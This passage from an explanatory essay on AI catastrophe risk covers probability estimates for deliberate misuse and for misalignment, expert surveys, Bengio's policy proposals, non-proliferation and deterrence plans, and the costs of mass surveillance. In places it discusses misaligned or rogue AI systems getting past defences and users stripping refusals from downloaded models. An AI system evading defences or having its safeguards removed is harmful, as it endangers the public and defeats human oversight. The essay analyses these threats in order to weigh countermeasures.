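Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes account of the conditions before it. Rapid progress, for example, makes both attempts and failed defences more likely. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely. With slow progress, there is a 20 percent chance of an attempt and a 10 percent chance that defences fail, so the risk is 2 percent. With fast progress, the chances are 80 and 70 percent, so the risk is 56 percent. The average risk is 29 percent. Averaging the inputs first gives 50 percent times 40 percent, or 20 percent, which understates the risk by almost a third. Bengio tells respondents who are unsure of their numbers to average the whole product, which avoids this mistake as long as they multiply numbers from the same future.

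The calculation about access also assumes that all users are equally dangerous, though a few are probably far more dangerous than the rest. Sotos suggests counting someone with three times the usual probability as three people, and shows that this works well as long as nobody's probability is above about 0.1.

The choice of whom to exclude can matter more than the number excluded. If ten of a million users each have a 10 percent chance of attempting an attack and the others pose no danger, PB is 65 percent. Admitting only a thousand users, chosen at random, would cut it to about 0.1 percent. But if the dangerous ten try harder than everyone else to get in and all succeed, PB stays at 65 percent even though 99.9 percent of users have lost access. A perfect screen would exclude only those ten people. No provider has such a screen, but the example shows why a large reduction in the number of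 users is weak evidence of a large reduction in risk.

Using one PD for both routes can reverse the ranking of the risks. An outsider with a harmful goal would often have to use a model some months behind the best, while a misaligned system might arise inside a leading company, with the newest model and enormous computing power. If defences stop a deliberate attack 90 percent of the time and a misaligned system 60 percent of the time, the earlier values give a risk of 4.5 percent from the intent route alone and 10 percent from misalignment alone. With a single PD of 0.8, the intent route looked almost twice as dangerous as the misalignment route.

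Statement B covers only what a person tells the system to do, so some respondents may count the system's refusals among the defences and others may forget them. Adding a separate probability that the agent accepts the goal makes this assumption explicit. If that probability is 20 percent, the intent route's 9 percent in the first example falls to 1.8 percent. But respondents should estimate it for the most compliant model that is capable enough and available to the person. If the person can download such a model and remove its refusals, the probability is close to 1.

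A high PB also doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of disaster, though the two are easy to confuse. ChaosGPT had a catastrophic goal and did no harm. For a superhuman system, PB could be close to 1 while the overall risk stayed low, if the system refused or the defences were very good.

### What experts have estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey relevant to these numbers. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons and could change their answers.

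The experts estimated a 21 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, with a confidence interval of 15 to 27.5 percent. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 12 percent. For misalignment, precautions lowered the estimate by 8 points, to 9 percent.

These figures cover a broader range of outcomes than the danger Bengio described. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a computer worm could cause losses that large without killing anyone. The weapons category also includes arms that governments develop for themselves. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, in which estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The different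 definitions presumably explain much of the gap between 21 percent and 0.35 percent.

Combining the survey's results into a single probability would be another mistake. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they didn't ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. One disaster could count under several headings, such as dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and competition between developers.

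Governments also can't use the survey to choose between precautions. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. The drop from 21 to 12 percent means that experts expect reasonable efforts to reduce the risk but still leave a substantial one.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, conducted years before the present generation of agents, compared deliberate misuse with other ways that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Assuming such a catastrophe occurred, respondents' median probabilities for the five main scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, but individual answers varied greatly. These results don't support treating either misuse or misalignment as a side issue.

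Precise numbers may matter less for the decision than these disagreements suggest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept that risk from an aircraft or a drug. Bengio told ABC News that he would devote the rest of his life to preventing a catastrophe even if its probability were 0.1 percent. An inexpensive measure that halves the risk is worth taking whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. The estimate matters much more for expensive or oppressive measures, which a small and uncertain benefit may not justify.

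### Matching measures to steps

*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, presented to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, lists four conditions for major harm that governments could influence: access to powerful systems, misalignment, raw intellectual power, and the scope of the actions a system can take. Bengio's proposals that year match the steps of the argument fairly well.

| Measure | What it changes | State in December 2026 |
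|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous AI beyond GPT-4 | Whether capable agents exist | Not adopted |
| Licences and limits on sharing weights | How many people have access | Some companies vet users, while others publish weights |
| Screening of requests | Whether a system acts on a harmful goal | Common for hosted models |
| Less poverty and injustice, better mental health care | How many people want to cause mass harm | No programme on the scale he proposed |
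| A treaty and an international agency | Who can build and use the most capable systems | Neither exists |
| Research on countermeasures | Whether defences hold | Under way, mostly in companies and national institutes |

Bengio's boldest proposal, in his May 2023 post, was that it would be a good start to ban powerful AI systems with autonomy and agency, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4". Companies have since made much stronger agents their main products, and anyone can download free ones. In his testimony, he also suggested strict rules or bans on training methods known to risk giving AI systems their own goals, such as reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

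A ban on agents would also have been hard to enforce. A developer could have complied by selling only a model that answers questions, and users could then have turned it into an agent by adding a scaffold. To stop that, the ban would have had to cover the models or what people do with them. A ban would also have blocked many useful applications. Bengio is now trying to make the safer kind of system attractive rather than waiting for a ban. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops non-agentic AI, in June 2025 with $30 million.

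Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a different kind of ban, on superintelligence. It would act on the first step and could reduce the risk from both routes, but it would leave existing agents in use. Congress hasn't passed the proposal.

Bengio compared access to powerful AI with permission to fly passenger jets, which only selected and trained people get. He proposed licences for companies and people who use highly capable systems, registration of models that take more than a set amount of computing to train, and a rule that only licensed organisations could obtain the most advanced models. He saw that this might concentrate power in a few corporations, so he wanted a substantial share of licence holders to be required to spread the benefits. The European Union's rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations come closest to his registration scheme, but they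 don't license users or prevent companies from publishing weights.

He also wanted to limit what AI systems can do in the world. People would have to register in person and show identification to open email and social media accounts, so that an agent couldn't create thousands of them. Biotechnology companies would face closer monitoring. Such rules would help even against an agent that somebody runs on a private computer, since it would still need accounts and suppliers. But the identification rule would also burden dissidents and people hiding from violent partners, who have good reasons not to identify themselves.

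The broadest proposals would reduce the number of people who might want a genocidal agent. Bengio called for food and health care for everyone, much less inequality, schooling that strengthens compassion and critical thinking, early treatment of mental illness and an end to war. These would lower *q* in the formula. Halving *q* nearly halves the risk when successful attacks are rare, but if *Nqs* is 1, it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 63 to 39 percent. Reforms on this scale would take decades, and they wouldn't remove every motive, since a well-fed, well-educated person might still want extinction in order to end suffering. The case for these reforms is much stronger if we count their other benefits, which would be enormous even if nobody ever built a dangerous AI.

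Bengio imagined a neutral organisation for international control that would combine the roles of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its work would include building a safe system that could defend people against a rogue AI. He argued that rival countries shared an interest in a treaty because a rogue AI could endanger all of them, much as fear of nuclear war had brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate. But each country also fears falling behind, and one that cheats might gain a decisive lead. Bengio wanted agreements "with real teeth" and expected governments to watch for secret projects in other states.

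In the testimony, he separately proposed that research on countermeasures be done in a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries, ideally run by independent nonprofits under multilateral oversight. Spreading the work out would make it harder for one government or company to take control of it. He praised Britain's new AI task force as a first step. That task force became the AI Security Institute, which ran the simulated break-ins. The institute gives governments early warning of what agents can do, but it belongs to one country and isn't the defensive network he described.

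Greater resilience lowers the risk from both routes, including from attackers whom every earlier measure has missed. It also requires less agreement between rival governments than the other measures do. A country can store food, protect its electricity grid or improve its hospitals without waiting for a treaty.

### Non-proliferation backed by threats

In the later *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share Bengio's concern with access but rely much less on cooperation. They treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI. Their plan combines deterrence between states, non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and competitiveness.

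The non-proliferation part is the one that bears on the intent route. It has three levers, each modelled on controls over other weapons.

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers, much as governments track fissile material. Chips could carry software that reports their location.
- Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
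- AI security means giving companies reasons to detect and block malicious use, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

Tracking chips, protecting weights and blocking requests all reduce the number of dangerous people with access, but each leaves a gap. Tracking chips would make it harder to train a powerful model in secret, but wouldn't necessarily reveal someone who rents a few servers to run an existing one. Protecting weights does nothing about models that companies choose to publish, and blocking requests works only where a provider controls the model. The plan would be much stronger with an agreement on open weights, but that needs international cooperation, which has so far been missing.

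For rivalry between states, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. The paper argues that the leading powers are already in this situation. The threat might discourage a reckless race to superintelligence, but it wouldn't deter a lone attacker who has no data centre to lose and expects to die. It could also lead to war if one government misjudged another's intentions. To reduce that danger, the paper recommends agreeing on steps of escalation, being more open about data centres, and building them far from cities.

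The plan differs most from Bengio's on weapons. Bengio wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons and eventually do away with armies. Under this plan, states would adopt AI-enabled weapons and build their own chip factories. A government could do this without trusting its rivals, which makes the plan easier to start. But a race in military AI may push developers to release systems before they are safe. The plan could then raise the risk from misalignment even as non-proliferation lowers the risk from terrorists.

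### The price of watching everyone

If a single person could cause a catastrophe, a government might conclude that it has to watch everybody. Bengio notes that some people have considered a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance of every citizen. He rejects the idea on practical as well as moral grounds. A government that had that much power and controlled a powerful AI would probably care more about staying in power than about preventing catastrophes, and nobody could correct its mistakes.

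Surveillance would also identify far too many people. In the earlier illustration, 60 of six billion adults want everyone dead. A test that identified 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other people would flag about six million innocent people, or roughly 100,000 for each dangerous person. No police force could investigate them all properly, and locking them up would be monstrous.

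Measures to keep AI from terrorists could themselves cause a catastrophe. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fear of terrorists could lead governments to keep AI in the hands of a trusted few and monitor everyone else. AI could then make a totalitarian regime unusually durable, because the regime would need fewer willing officials and its AI systems, unlike a dictator, wouldn't die. Any estimate of a measure's effect on risk has to include such side effects. For example, a measure that lowers the risk of a terrorist catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent isn't worth taking if it adds a 2 percent risk of permanent tyranny.

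Hendrycks and colleagues recommend monitoring only as much as necessary to make the risk negligible. In practice, this favours watching a few dangerous activities, such as very large training runs or orders for the DNA of known pathogens, over watching the whole population. Narrow monitoring would miss some attackers, especially those who run a downloaded model at home, and other defences would have to stop them.
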